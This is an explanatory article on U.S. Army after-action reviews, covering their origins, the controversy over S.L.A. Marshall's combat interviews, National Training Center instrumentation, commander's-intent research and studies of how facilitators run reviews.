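# After-action reviews and structured debriefing as a way to build shared understanding

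## What an after-action review is

An after-action review (AAR) is a guided discussion in which the people who carried out a task compare what they intended with what happened, work out why the two differed, and decide what to change. The U.S. Army developed it in the 1970s to give feedback after training exercises. People in medicine, aviation and business have since adopted versions of it, often using the more general term "debrief."

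Morrison and Meliza (1999), in *Foundations of the After Action Review Process*, illustrate the after-action review with a fictional tank company. During an exercise, one platoon has to cross open ground while another covers it. The covering fire never comes, and the enemy destroys the crossing platoon. In the review afterwards, members of the company establish that the plan contained an implied task, which it required but did not spell out. The covering platoon had to hold a position from which it could see the enemy and shoot if the other platoon came under attack. They also find that the covering platoon reached this position late. The company may then choose a method of tying covering fire to movement and use it in future.

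A review can be much smaller than this. In an example from the U.S. Army's *Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013), a squad that has just destroyed an enemy observation post talks through the fight on the spot, using pinecones to represent its members.

### The Army's definition

Morrison and Meliza take their definition from the Army's Training Circular 25-20 of 1993, which describes the AAR as "a professional discussion of an event, focused on performance standards". In it soldiers discover for themselves what happened, why it happened, and how to keep up their strengths and mend their weaknesses. Morrison and Meliza break this into three questions:

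1. What happened? The participants try to settle the facts, meaning the important actions and outcomes of the simulated battle.
2. Why did it happen? They look for the causes of the actions and outcomes that mattered most.
3. How can the unit do better? They choose remedies, such as a change to standing procedures or more practice of a basic drill.

The phrase "for themselves" in the definition distinguishes the AAR from the critique, an older method in which a senior umpire lectured the unit on its errors. The phrase already appeared in FM 25-101, an earlier U.S. Army training manual. In an AAR, a facilitator asks questions and leaves the conclusions to the participants. In large exercises, the facilitator is usually an observer/controller, a trainer from outside the unit who has watched the exercise. The U.S. Army objects to the critique because it offers a single viewpoint and, by dwelling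 on what went wrong, discourages people from speaking openly.

Later Army guidance adds the question "What did the unit set out to do?" before the other three. The 1993 wording covers this only in the phrase about performance standards, but it deserves to be a separate question. Unless the group agrees on the purpose of the task and what would have counted as success, it has no standard for judging what happened. In the tank company, the group can identify a late arrival as a cause of the disaster only once everyone accepts that another platoon was relying on that position.

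The AAR is still Army doctrine. The U.S. Army's *FM 7-0 Training* (2021) defines it as a guided analysis of performance, held during and after an event to improve future performance. The U.S. Army's *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025) announces TC 7-0.1, a new circular on AARs.

### What counts as a debrief

Four elements distinguish a debrief from the many other work conversations that resemble an AAR, and each element excludes some of them.

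Participants in an after-action review have to learn actively, by reconstructing and interpreting the event themselves. A session in which a coach tells them how to improve does not qualify.

The intent of an after-action review must be developmental, which excludes performance appraisals. This requirement draws on research about appraisals, which found that people rate others less accurately when they know the ratings will affect administrative decisions, and that people who fear punishment become defensive and share less. Developmental intent is different from psychological safety, which is a team's shared belief that admitting errors and asking questions will not bring punishment. The organiser sets the intent, but participants may still stay silent if they do not believe it is safe to speak.

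A debrief also concerns specific events. A general discussion of a team's strengths and weaknesses is not a debrief, and neither is 360-degree feedback, in which a person's managers, peers and subordinates comment on their overall competence. Discussing a particular episode lets people examine what they noticed, what they concluded and what they then did, and gives them something definite to plan for.

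Finally, a debrief must draw on more than one source of information. In a team, the members' separate accounts are enough. A single person can also have a debrief if an observer or a recording adds something besides that person's own memory, but a private diary does not qualify. Multiple sources are needed partly because each person saw only a piece of the event, and partly because people take feedback more seriously when they believe it.

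The Army's practice is in tension with the demand for developmental intent. *Establishing an Intellectual and Theoretical Foundation for the After Action Review Process* (Bliss, Minnis and colleagues, 2011) describes AARs as collaborative meetings for learning more than as critical evaluations. Yet the U.S. Army also presents the AAR as a critical tool for evaluating training, and commanders use the results to judge how proficient their units are. A soldier could reasonably wonder whether a given meeting is for learning or for evaluation. Army guidance reduces the problem, for instance by having participants refer to "the platoon leader" instead of naming the lieutenant, but the commander who wants the unit to be frank also rates it.

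### The written report and the trauma debriefing

The abbreviation AAR can be confusing because it also stands for after-action report. The California Cadet Corps' *Curriculum on Leadership* defines the review as the analysis of the event and the report as the written record of that review. In the Army, the commander decides the report's format and content, and the next higher commander comments on it and may pass it on to other units. A report can share a lesson with people who weren't at the event, but they receive its conclusions without having taken part in the discussion that produced them. Even a well-written report is weak evidence that the participants agreed, because one person may have written it alone afterwards.

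Debriefing also has a clinical meaning. After a disaster or a violent incident, counsellors may lead those affected through what they saw and felt to try to limit later distress. Critical incident stress debriefing is one form of this. An AAR instead examines how a group does its work, so findings about the benefit or harm of trauma debriefing do not carry over to it.

### Commander's intent

Army reviews measure performance against commander's intent, the stated purpose and desired result of an order. The term entered U.S. Army operations doctrine in 1982. Like its model, the German *Auftragstaktik*, or mission-oriented command, commander's intent lets subordinates use their judgement in reaching the goal. Under the Army's 1993 definition, the statement should be concise, soldiers two levels below the commander should understand it, and it should keep them working towards the goal even when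 the plan no longer applies.

An intent statement is there mainly so that a subordinate knows what his task is for and can find another way to serve the same end if the task becomes impossible or he finishes it early. The military-history site Armchair General has a story about a scout sergeant who played the pivotal part in rescuing a failing attack. At the review the next morning, he had to explain how he had known he was at the decisive point. He answered that he had read the operations order and remembered the commander's intent, which included grabbing hold of the enemy's shoulder. The anecdote is flattering, but it shows how a review can reveal whether someone understood the intent or was lucky, when the result alone would look the same.

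Writing down a purpose is harder than it sounds. One brigade commander at the National Training Center, the Army's exercise ground in California, took pride in his intent statements, but the one he wrote for an attack there consisted mostly of instructions to each unit about how to proceed. When a battalion commander later asked him to clarify the battalion's mission, he replied with some irritation that the battalion had to get one thing right or another force would not get through. That reply was arguably the better statement of intent. Even a good statement leaves things out. Researchers on command distinguish explicit intent, the wording of the order, from implicit intent, the leader's unspoken expectations and picture of the ideal solution.

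A commander who delegates by purpose therefore has more difficulty knowing whether his subordinates understood him than one who gives detailed orders. He can check whether they followed a list of steps, but he cannot see how they interpreted a purpose, and what they do depends on that interpretation. While events follow the plan, nobody needs to consult the purpose, so a misreading does no harm and goes unnoticed. It becomes apparent when the plan breaks down, often while the commander is somewhere else.

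An experiment with four active-duty battalions, reported in 2000, gives some idea of how large the gap can be. Each battalion commander wrote an order that included a statement of intent. His four company commanders wrote their own orders from it and briefed them back to him, so he could correct them. An investigator then presented them all with two invented situations. In one, the enemy or the terrain kept the company from completing its mission, though it could still serve the battalion's wider aim. In the other, the company had succeeded easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders described what they would expect their company commanders to do, and the company commanders described what they would do.

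That made 32 responses. The battalion commanders judged 17 of them to match their intent, but only 11, or 34 percent of the 32, were real matches. In three of the other six, the company commander had misinterpreted the information and arrived at the expected action by coincidence. In the remaining three, the battalion commander accepted an action that differed substantially from what he had described because the subordinate was thinking along the right lines.

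The company commanders who failed generally did not refer to the statement of intent. Some kept to the assigned mission after events had made it obsolete. In a few cases the two officers meant different things by a doctrinal term such as "delay". Long acquaintance did not obviously help, although some pairs had worked together for a week and others for as long as 21 months. The numbers are small, and the investigator designed the situations to break the plan, so the one-third figure does not estimate how often subordinates understand their commanders in ordinary operations. The experiment does show that serious misunderstandings can remain after a briefing, and that a commander may not notice them even when looking at his subordinate's answer.

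### Better performance and shared understanding

A review can help the unit do the task better next time. It can also give the unit's members, and the person they work for, a shared account of what happened and what they were trying to achieve. If that account lasts, it forms part of a shared mental model, which is the overlap between team members' understanding of the task, their roles and one another.

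In its doctrine, the U.S. Army defines the AAR by its aim of improving performance, but also asks the facilitator to gather views from participants ranging from riflemen to the opposing force in order to build a common understanding of the event. Bliss and colleagues likewise say an AAR should produce, among other things, a common appreciation of the battle. Shared understanding may often improve performance, but a performance improvement after an AAR is weak evidence that shared understanding caused it.

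Suppose that the tank company repeats its exercise and the covering platoon arrives on time. Its leader may now understand that another platoon's survival depends on that position, or he may have learned only to set off earlier because the company agreed on it, or he may just know the route from the first time. The score is the same in each case. The differences show when something changes, such as the enemy blocking the road to the position. A leader who understands what the position was for will look for another spot with the same view, while one who has only learned to leave early will be stopped at the roadblock. Similarly, the three lucky company commanders in the battalion experiment took the right actions even though their understanding was wrong.

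A group can also agree about what went wrong and still repeat the mistake. *Learning in the Thick of It* (Darling, Parry and Moore, 2005), a *Harvard Business Review* article for managers, starts from the complaint that AARs identify past mistakes but rarely improve later performance.

Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the account is true. People who discuss an event can settle on a version that none of them would have given alone. Bliss and colleagues advise facilitators to guard against false memories by having team members check one another and by showing recordings of the action. Participants therefore have to hold the same version of events, and that version has to fit the record.

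Times, hits and expert ratings measure performance. To find out whether people share an understanding, someone has to ask them separately what the purpose was and what they would do in a new situation, then compare the answers. The battalion experiment led to a training method that does this. A unit's executive officer, the second-in-command, films the commander reasoning aloud about how he expects his subordinates to respond to an unforeseen event, and films each subordinate reasoning about the same event. They then watch the recordings together. The executive officer has to check whether the chosen actions match and also look for differences in the reasoning, such as another reading of doctrine or a lower tolerance for acting on incomplete information.

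Research on after-action reviews has mostly focused on performance rather than shared understanding. Bliss and colleagues found in 2011 that investigations of the reviews' effectiveness had been "few and anecdotal", and they called for experiments to test whether changing how people run a review affects how well they perform afterwards. A commander can learn from such experiments whether reviews are worth the time they take, but not whether his company commanders would know what to do if the plan failed, unless the experimenters also ask about that.

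## Establishing what happened, from wartime interviews to the National Training Center

Participants in an after-action review have to agree on what happened before they can discuss why. Garvin (2000), in *The U.S. Army's After Action Reviews*, describes how people under stress remember fast-moving events badly, so their stories conflict and the discussion slows down or stops. If, in the tank company's exercise, the leader of the covering platoon is sure he reached his position on time and the survivors of the other platoon are sure he did not, the company cannot usefully ask why he was late.

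Soldiers call the facts of an exercise "ground truth", which in practice means a record that does not depend on any participant's memory or opinion. The participants also have to accept the record, and they may reject even a correct one if they think the person who made it was guessing. Until the 1970s, the people who scored Army exercises mostly guessed, and the AAR grew out of the Army's attempts to do better.

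### Interviews after combat

Morrison and Meliza trace the AAR partly to Samuel Lyman Atwood Marshall, a Detroit newspaperman who became an Army historian in the Second World War. The Army sent him to the Pacific, where he found that he could not reconstruct battles from official records. On Makin Island in November 1943, American troops fought off a Japanese counterattack at night, and afterwards even the commanders could not say how one part of the fight related to another. Marshall had them assemble the survivors and questioned the whole group for several hours a day over four days. He compared the work to a jigsaw puzzle with no missing pieces. American Heritage's *The Secret of the Soldiers Who Didn’t Shoot* quotes his conclusion that "every fact of the fight was procurable".

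*S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire* (Chambers, 2003) draws on an interview with Frank Brennan, who escorted Marshall to the front in Korea as a young lieutenant in 1953. Almost half a century later, Brennan recalled that Marshall would sit in a sandbag bunker with about half a dozen enlisted men and sergeants, usually within hours of the action and with none of their officers present. Marshall told them he was trying to find out what had happened and promised not to use their names. He asked where each man had been, what he had seen and what the others had done, then tried to fit their answers together. A session took an hour or two, and he made only occasional notes on a stenographer's pad. When Brennan once asked whether the men were telling a general what he wanted to hear, Marshall replied with something like "It's the best we can do."

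He did not always work this way. In 1944 he advised the Army's field historians in Europe to write down every witness's full name and rank, and he did not reach the troops who had landed in Normandy until several weeks after the landings. Morrison and Meliza report that he and his colleagues had conducted more than 2,000 interviews after combat in the European theatre by the end of the war.

When the Army later designed the AAR, it wanted the same objectivity and lack of punishment that it saw in Marshall's wartime interviews. But Marshall pieced together the account himself and took it away with him, whereas in an AAR the participants put the account together and keep it.

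### The dispute over Marshall's reliability

Marshall became famous for *Men Against Fire* (1947), in which he claimed that no more than a quarter of American infantrymen, and on average about 15 percent, fired their weapons during an engagement. He supposedly based this claim on the group interviews. Harold Leinbaugh, who had commanded a rifle company in Europe, thought the claim absurd and began to look for its source. His inquiries prompted Roger Spiller, a historian at the Army's staff college, to do the same.

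*S. L. A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* (Spiller, 1988) reported that Marshall had hinted at commanding infantry in combat, although his service file showed no such command. The evidence about his interviews was more damaging. According to American Heritage, which described Spiller's findings at length, Marshall put the number of companies he had interviewed at about 400, then 603, then over 500. He also said each company took two to four days. At that rate he would have finished 400 in the autumn of 1946, long after the war ended. John Westover, the assistant who usually sat in on the interviews, could not remember Marshall ever asking who had fired, and the surviving notebooks contain no statistics. Spiller concluded that the systematic collection of data "appears to have been an invention".

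The total of 2,000 interviews combines the work of a whole team of historians, and many may have been with groups much smaller than a company, so it does not refute him.

Evidence from Makin complicates Marshall's claim that too few soldiers fired their weapons. The Army's history of the battle, which two other historians edited and partly rewrote from his manuscript, criticizes men for shooting wildly at trees and bushes. Engen (2011), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, cites Marshall's memoirs, where he says he chose not to report the excessive firing at the time because he already believed that too little firing was the more serious problem. Engen also looked at Canadian records. British and Canadian weapons specialists studied more than 100 rifle companies in north-west Europe in 1944 and 1945, interviewing officers and privates about how they used their weapons, and do not seem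 to have found widespread failure to fire. Engen admits that their silence is not positive evidence, but these teams were well placed to notice the problem.

Marshall had defenders. One reader wrote to American Heritage that critics had singled out the firing figures only because some former soldiers found them insulting. Another, in a letter that American Heritage (1989) printed that December, pointed out that officers with combat experience were willing to accept his premise in 1947. Their acceptance is some evidence in his favour, although James Gavin, who had commanded the 82nd Airborne Division, called the claim "absolutely false". Jordan (2002) expected the argument over accuracy to remain inconclusive and instead asked why Marshall's figure had risen by the Korean War. He attributed the rise more to changes in how the Army organised its units than to training. Brennan's testimony does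 not support the original figure either. He recalled that firing came up only incidentally in Korea, and Chambers thinks the figure was probably a guess.

Spiller distinguished the statistic from the technique. He credited Marshall with popularising the group interview and noted that the National Training Center used a version of it. This seems fair, but the affair exposes a weakness in the method. Although soldiers in a group can correct one another about where a machine gun was, they cannot correct an interviewer who has decided beforehand what the problem is and writes the account after they have gone.

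### The umpire's critique

Training exercises don't use live fire against people, so someone has to decide who would have been killed. Before the 1970s, Army umpires did this. They judged whether an assault on a defended position had succeeded by the attackers' numbers, speed and noise. Morrison and Meliza describe the umpires as ill-equipped and badly placed to see what was happening.

The senior umpire's critique was a lecture, given well after the mock battle had ended, that included his estimate of the outcome. Soldiers resented its often negative tone. They could also dismiss any criticism, because the umpire's opinion was the only evidence for the result he was judging. A platoon leader who heard that he had lost half his men through carelessness could tell himself that he had not lost them at all. By the early 1970s, the view was spreading quickly in the Army that critiques were making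 units worse. The people who ran and took part in exercises still wanted some kind of feedback, so the Army first needed a more believable way of deciding who had been hit.

### Telescopes and numbered helmets

In 1971 General William Westmoreland, then the Army's Chief of Staff, asked a board of officers to find better ways to train units. The board was interested in a system of lasers and detectors that could register hits automatically, but expected it to take at least 12 years to develop and field. It asked the Army Research Institute, the Army's behavioural-science laboratory, for something to use in the meantime.

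The institute started in 1972 and the next year fielded Squad Combat Operations Exercises (Simulation), or SCOPES, for small infantry units on foot. Each soldier had his own number on his helmet and a six-power telescope on his rifle. To shoot an opponent, he read the man's number through the telescope, fired a blank and called out the number to a controller. The controller passed it to a counterpart on the other side, who declared that soldier a casualty.

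The scheme was crude, but it tied each casualty to something a particular person saw. A soldier who kept his helmet behind a wall was harder to kill than one who crossed open ground, regardless of how an umpire might have judged the noise. Afterwards, soldiers could learn who had shot them and from where. A follow-up, REALTRAIN (Realistic Training), extended the approach to tanks, anti-tank weapons and mixed forces. The Army published training circulars on SCOPES in 1973 and REALTRAIN in 1975.

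In early trials of these methods, participants began meeting on their own initiative to work out what had happened to them. Researchers at the institute then developed a review method to go with the new equipment, and the first recorded AARs took place in SCOPES and REALTRAIN exercises. The institute's first guide for Army leaders on running an AAR appeared in 1979 and drew on observations of REALTRAIN.

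In studies published between 1976 and 1979, the institute found that units trained with SCOPES and REALTRAIN learned tactical skills effectively and considered the exercises engaging. None of the studies tested the AAR separately. The units fought realistic battles against live opponents, saw the consequences of their mistakes at once and then discussed them, and any part of this could have produced the improvement. To isolate the effect of the discussion, the researchers would have needed to compare these units with others that trained with the same telescopes and helmets but then had either no discussion or an old-fashioned critique. The Army reasonably adopted the whole package quickly because it worked, but did so without knowing how much the AAR itself contributed.

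### The National Training Center

The National Training Center adopted the AAR and made it standard, but the method already existed. When the Center held its first force-on-force manoeuvres, in which one unit fights another, in 1982, the guide to AARs was already three years old. Many accounts, including Garvin's, give a different origin. Garvin writes that the Army introduced the AAR in the mid-1970s and originally designed it to capture lessons from the simulated battles at its national training centres. These two statements do not fit together well, because the Center's first manoeuvres came several years later.

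The laser system that the board had wanted in 1971 arrived in 1980 as the Multiple Integrated Laser Engagement System, or MILES, and the National Training Center was the first place to use it. Soldiers and vehicles carried detectors that registered hits and lasers that simulated weapons fire. MILES was more accurate than reading numbers through a telescope, gave feedback faster and needed far fewer controllers.

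Lasers were only part of the Center's record. Garvin describes three sources that its staff pool to verify the facts:

- Observer/controllers shadow individual officers throughout an exercise. About 600 of them may cover a force of 3,000 to 4,000, or one for every five to seven participants. They know the ground and have seen the battle plans, so they can arbitrate when people disagree.
- Instruments on board the vehicles track position and movement, and the laser system logs when and where each weapon fired and whether it hit.
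- Video cameras at important points film the troops, and audiotapes preserve the timing and wording of radio messages.

With all this available, soldiers at the Center have little trouble establishing what happened. The AAR was the Center's main form of feedback, so units that trained there got used to it. In 1983 the institute adapted the Center's guidebook for trainers at units' home bases. Even so, line officers took about a decade to fully embrace the practice, according to the Army's chief of staff. Garvin places the turning point in the Gulf War, when small groups of soldiers held reviews in foxholes and around vehicles without being told to.

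Those soldiers usually had no cameras or observer/controllers. Garvin writes that away from the training centres, a group mostly has to combine its members' accounts in a way that resembles "majority rules". He advises holding the review on the same day if possible, bringing in outsiders who watched, and agreeing beforehand on how to settle disagreements. This is close to what Marshall did on Makin. Without a recording, nobody may notice if most of a platoon misread the ground in the same way.

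### What the enemy saw

At the Center, a unit fights a trained opposing force, whose members can also attend the review. L. E. Word, who had served there as a senior observer/controller, urged trainers in the 1980s to invite them. According to Morrison and Meliza's summary of his advice, the opponents contribute their own view of the battle and figures for casualties inflicted and suffered that a unit would not normally know during a fight.

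The opponents' view is useful because many tactics depend on what the enemy believes. For example, a company might send one platoon noisily to the left to draw attention away from an attack on the right. Position data can show that the platoon went left on time, but only the defenders can say whether they noticed it and took it seriously. Without their account, the company might wrongly credit the diversion for its success.

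Opponents cannot always join the review. In most computer-based exercises, software controls the enemy, so there is no one to ask. After a large live exercise, each platoon and company holds its own review, and it is difficult to find the opponents that a given platoon fought.

### When there is too much to watch

In the 1980s, the Army also began to train tank crews in Simulation Networking, or SIMNET, a system of linked vehicle simulators that let whole units fight on a shared virtual battlefield. In live exercises, trainers received periodic updates on where vehicles were and whether they had been hit. SIMNET supplied nearly continuous data that also covered speed, gun direction, fuel and ammunition. Trainers could replay a battle from above or from an invisible vehicle driving through it.

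Reviews in SIMNET were hard to run at first. The developers had wanted units to train without instructors or umpires, as they would fight in war, and had planned to judge performance mainly by who won, so the early system had no tools for summarising the data. A group might have to watch a replay of a 15-minute engagement, trying to keep track of every vehicle, just to learn that two of a platoon's four tanks had fired. A table of rounds fired by each tank shows this at a glance.

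The institute sponsored software to produce such tables and graphs. The first version, begun in 1990, ran on a computer that could do only one task at a time, so trainers could not start preparing displays until the exercise was over. They regularly took longer than the 10 to 20 minutes that units were willing to wait. The software also could not play back radio messages in sync with the pictures. A successor prepared displays automatically during the battle and had a selection ready within 10 minutes of the end.

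Different displays are useful for different questions. A timeline that shows a unit making many long halts may explain why it reached its attack position late, the kind of information the tank company needed about its covering platoon. *A Guide to Standardizing After Action Review (AAR) Aids* (Meliza, 1998) includes a graph of one platoon's shooting. One tank never fired, another fired many rounds without a hit, and a third scored many hits but only one kill. Meliza warns that such a graph can differ markedly from what the group remembers.

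A count of shots can also mislead. In another of Meliza's examples, one tank fights the enemy for several minutes without any help from its platoon. Someone who saw only a table of shots might conclude that the other three crews were slow or timid. Meliza adds snapshots of the moment before the firing began, with lines marking which vehicles could see each other. The tank that fought had a clear view of three of the four enemy tanks but could not see anyone from its own platoon. At least two of the others could not see any enemy to shoot at.

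Marshall's critics made the same objection to *Men Against Fire*. Engen lists several reasons a rifleman might not fire, including orders to hold fire and the lack of a visible target, and a percentage alone does not distinguish these from reluctance to kill. Even the snapshot explains only why the crews did not fire, not how the platoon became so scattered that only one tank could fight. The platoon leader may have misread the map, or the crews may have understood the plan differently, and finding out requires asking them.

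There is some evidence that questioning in the reviews did not improve as much as the recording of exercises. Bliss, Minnis and colleagues (2010), in *A Theoretical and Practical Evaluation of the U.S. Army's After Action Review*, used a checklist of good practice to observe six reviews at the National Training Center over a video link. They found plenty of raw data from the exercise recordings but no accurate summary of what the data meant. Facilitators often showed videos that had little to do with the discussion, and the soldiers mostly listened. The sample was small, and the participants may have been quieter than usual because they knew they were being recorded. The researchers also judged the reviews generally effective. Even so, more footage would probably not have helped much, since the center was already the Army's best-instrumented site.

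Suppliers now propose to collect still more data. In *Transforming the after action review* (2026), a talk at the ITEC conference that April, Paddy Little, the founder of the defence company Cervus, presented a future in which reviews become "immersive, data-rich ecosystems" for NATO forces. According to the talk's summary, advanced analytics could provide objective insight into people's performance and into their decisions and stress under operational conditions. This is a supplier's view of what reviews could become, not evidence that U.S. Army units have such systems. Even if a facilitator could use one to show that a platoon leader's stress rose sharply just before he halted, the facilitator would still have to ask him what he thought was happening.

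## How the Army's review is run

Much of the work of a formal after-action review comes before the meeting. To ask a platoon leader why he halted, for example, the facilitator must already know that he halted and have picked that moment out of everything else that happened.

The U.S. Army distinguishes formal from informal reviews by how much preparation they take. A squad can hold an informal review on the spot, using pinecones as a map, and FM 7-0, the Army's 2021 training manual, encourages leaders to hold one whenever a unit's performance calls for it. A formal review needs a prepared site, maps or recordings, and people to support it. Formal reviews are usual for companies and larger units, but a platoon may get one when outsiders are evaluating it.

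Morrison and Meliza give the usual review lengths from the Army's 1993 circular. Platoons meet first, for 30 to 45 minutes. Companies follow, for about an hour, and battalions and higher units take about two hours. Everyone in a squad or platoon attends its review. In a company or larger unit, training often has to continue, so perhaps only the commanders, other leaders and the opposing commander can attend. A tank driver who misread the plan will probably not be at the battalion's review, so the battalion depends on his platoon having found the mistake earlier.

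### Before the meeting

Under FM 7-0, the commander decides in advance who will lead the review, which parts of the operation it will cover, and where and when it will take place. Leaders also schedule stopping points during the exercise, such as when the unit reaches a new position, when it has secured an objective, or just after the commander has issued the order. A review right after the order could catch a misunderstanding before anyone acts on it.

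The commander also chooses the evaluators, who watch the exercise and may lead the review. They should have done the job they are evaluating, and those from outside the unit should be at least equal in rank to its leader. If the commander cannot get both rank and experience, the Army prefers experience, such as a staff sergeant who has served as a tank platoon sergeant over a sergeant first class, one rank higher, who has not. Before the exercise, the unit's leaders read the training and evaluation outlines, which list the Army's standards for each task.

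During the exercise, an evaluator goes where the important tasks will happen, which is not always beside the unit's leader. In Morrison and Meliza's fictional tank company, the evaluator needed to be near the position from which the covering platoon was supposed to shoot, because he would have learned little about the missing covering fire by staying with the company commander. Evaluators wear camouflage and move as the soldiers do so that they don't reveal the unit's position. They note the date and time of each observation, which lets the facilitator merge their notes into one sequence.

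The facilitator then selects the events to discuss. He can arrange them in the order they happened, which helps soldiers remember them, or group them by function, such as intelligence or supply, which suits staff officers. If time is short, he can cover only the key events. Finally, he rehearses. The drawback of this preparation is that the facilitator has formed a view of what matters before any participant has spoken.

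### The tank company's review, step by step

The facilitator opens by explaining the purpose of the meeting, asking everyone to contribute, and saying that nobody has all the answers, whatever their rank. He then goes over the training objectives and the standards for each task. Next, the facilitator or the commander can restate the mission and the commander's plan, but FM 7-0 also suggests having subordinate leaders do it. This seems the better choice if the aim is to find out what those leaders understood.

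The tank company makes its main discovery, the implied task, at this early stage, when it compares the two platoons' parts of the plan.

Morrison and Meliza do not supply the dialogue, but the gap might come to light if the facilitator asked each platoon leader what the position was for. The leader of the crossing platoon might say it was there to protect him, while the other might say it was a good place to wait for the next phase of the attack. Both could have repeated the written order correctly, and neither would have learned of the disagreement from a lecture about punctuality.

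Next, the opposing commander explains his plan, using the same map. He might tell the company when he first saw the crossing platoon and whether he was worried about fire from anywhere else. The facilitator then takes the group through events in order and asks several people for their accounts of each one. He might ask the leader of the covering platoon to describe the move to the position rather than ask "Were you late?", which would get a yes or a no and perhaps an argument. The leader can then mention whatever seemed important at the time, and his drivers can add to it. In the fictional review, this discussion reveals that the covering platoon arrived late.

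Once the company agrees on the facts, it looks more closely at the outcomes that mattered most. The loss of the crossing platoon has at least two causes here, the late arrival and the unstated task. An earlier start would fix only the late arrival, and the next platoon leader to receive an order with no stated task could make the same mistake with a different position.

Morrison and Meliza end the story with the company considering ways to tie covering fire to movement, and do not describe a later operation. The obvious change would be for the next order to require the covering platoon to report that it can see the enemy before the other platoon leaves cover, and to say what both should do if that report never comes. The company might also put this rule in its standing procedures so that future orders would not need to repeat it.

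The group also names what it did well and should keep doing, and decides who is responsible for each change. The Joint Readiness Training Center, an Army exercise ground at Fort Polk in Louisiana, suggested spending a quarter of the meeting on what happened, a quarter on why, and half on how to fix it (Salter and Klein, *After Action Reviews*, 2007). In an hour-long company review, that leaves 15 minutes to establish what happened, which is realistic only if someone has already assembled a good record. At the end, the facilitator sums up, links the conclusions to future training, and leaves so that the soldiers can talk among themselves.

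### Reasons for the design

The Army says it uses open questions because they let soldiers answer with what was significant to them and are less likely to put them on the defensive. Open questions also give the facilitator more information, because a yes-or-no question can only confirm or rule out something he has already thought of.

An outside leader has no decisions to defend and may have seen parts of the exercise that the participants missed. He is supposed to stay out of the argument so that the unit regards both the problems and the solutions as its own. But FM 7-0 also allows a facilitator who took part in the training, and a squad reviewing its own fight in the field will rarely have anyone else.

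FM 7-0 also tells leaders to stress the Army's standard for each task and not to judge the unit a success or a failure. A unit can win a mock battle because the enemy blundered, so the result is a poor guide to how well the unit carried out its tasks. The tank company can answer and act on a question like "Was the covering platoon in position before the crossing began?", but it would learn almost nothing from a failing grade about what to change.

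Holding the review soon after the event helps because people still remember what they saw and thought, but it gives the facilitator less time to sort notes and prepare displays.

The Army wants soldiers to discover the lessons for themselves, but it also wants the facilitator to guide them to conclusions that are "doctrinally sound" and consistent with its standards. Salter and Klein describe the result as guided discovery learning, in which the facilitator gives direction without joining the discussion. This is reasonable when the soldiers' experience leads towards the doctrine. When it doesn't, the facilitator may be tempted to keep asking until somebody gives the answer he had in mind. If he does, he records that answer on his chart without finding out what the unit thinks.

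### What Salter and Klein saw at Fort Polk

Staff at the Joint Readiness Training Center suspected that their reviews needed work and asked for an outside assessment. In 2006 Salter and Klein's team examined 40 platoon and company reviews there, six in person and 34 on videotape. Most of the tapes had been recorded over the previous six months. The team compared each review with the 1993 circular, interviewed observer/controllers and sat in on their training.

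Some of the reviews were excellent. After one, several soldiers, including the platoon sergeant, went up to thank the observer/controller. Nearly all the facilitators knew the steps and clearly wanted to help. But many, including some of the most experienced, talked too much and turned the discussion into a lecture.

When a review covered topics of little use to the unit, prepared slides were often the reason. The facilitator or the unit's commander had chosen the topics in advance, and the facilitator felt obliged to get through them. One facilitator asked a unit whether it had taken any detainees, heard that it had not, and discussed detainee operations anyway. Another tried to get a unit to adopt his checklist for inspecting soldiers and equipment before combat, although its members told him they already used their own.

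Facilitators also found silence hard to bear. Some answered their own questions when nobody spoke. Others always called on the platoon leader or the first sergeant, and after a few minutes everyone else stopped trying to answer. Salter and Klein point out that asking the platoon leader about the mission guarantees the right answer, whereas a driver may say something quite different. The driver's answer is therefore more useful for finding out whether the unit shares an understanding of its mission.

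Participation usually improved in the last part of the review, when the unit assessed itself. This part worked best when the facilitator began with the lowest-ranking soldiers. Every driver and gunner had something to offer, which the platoon's leaders then confirmed or disputed. When the leaders went first, they raised most of the ideas themselves and left the others little to add, whether or not rank also made the others less candid.

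In one unit's discussion of an accidental shot, persistent questioning uncovered a gap in training. The immediate cause was that a soldier had not put his weapon on safe, but the group went on to learn that he had had very little training on that weapon. The platoon leader said he would make sure everyone was proficient with all the platoon's weapons.

Salter and Klein describe general tendencies rather than giving counts because, they explain, good and bad moments in the same review tended to cancel out. They also did not choose which tapes they received. For both reasons, we cannot tell from their study what share of reviews became lectures. They saw soldiers lose interest when the lecturing began, but they did not test whether units that sat through lectures learned less.

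Other researchers had found similar results. Salter and Klein cite work from 1987 in which Downs, Johnson and Fallesen coded six taped reviews of command groups training on a battle simulation. The leaders made 1,959 comments and asked 354 questions, a ratio of about 5.5 to 1. Most of the questions were about what somebody had done, and few were about the reasoning behind it. Participation was highest where the leader asked the most questions. The link is only suggestive, because there were only six tapes and a talkative group may make it easier for a leader to ask questions. In a later study of platoon and company tapes from the Army's training centres, only a quarter showed high participation. Given these findings and the mostly silent soldiers that Bliss and his colleagues watched at the National Training Center, Fort Polk was probably not an exception.

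The training of observer/controllers probably contributed. At Fort Polk it lasted three days and included only one 80-minute class on reviews. The class had 74 slides, some of which warned against lecturing. After that, new observer/controllers learned mainly by watching a colleague, who might not run reviews well. Salter and Klein recommended more practice and unannounced visits by senior staff. They also wanted observer/controllers, who worked in pairs, to feel free to interrupt each other when one began to monopolise the meeting.

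They also drafted a rating scale to give facilitators feedback on their performance. It describes poor, satisfactory and good behaviour on 23 points. Its suggested times for the parts of the meeting add up to just under two hours, roughly double the usual length of a company review. These reviews came at the end of a whole training rotation, which may justify the extra time, but such a schedule would do little to discourage a facilitator who feels he must cover everything.

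### Current doctrine

The Army has since rewritten its guidance without changing the basic procedure. The general principles are in ADP 7-0, whose current edition came out in April 2024 (U.S. Army, *ADP 7-0 Training now available*). FM 7-0 sets out the procedure described above, and TC 7-0.1 covers reviews in more detail. TC 7-0.1 is one of four circulars on managing training, a series the Army had completed by January 2026.

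In its summary of TC 7-0.1, the U.S. Army emphasises what happens after the meeting. A unit may retrain at once, revise its standing procedures or pass its lessons to others. The circular also covers reviews during lane training, in which a small unit practises a task, holds a review and tries again until it reaches the standard. Soldiers can find out within hours this way whether their remedy works. If the tank company could repeat its crossing the same afternoon, it would learn whether the new order was clear, particularly if the trainers blocked the route to the covering position the second time.

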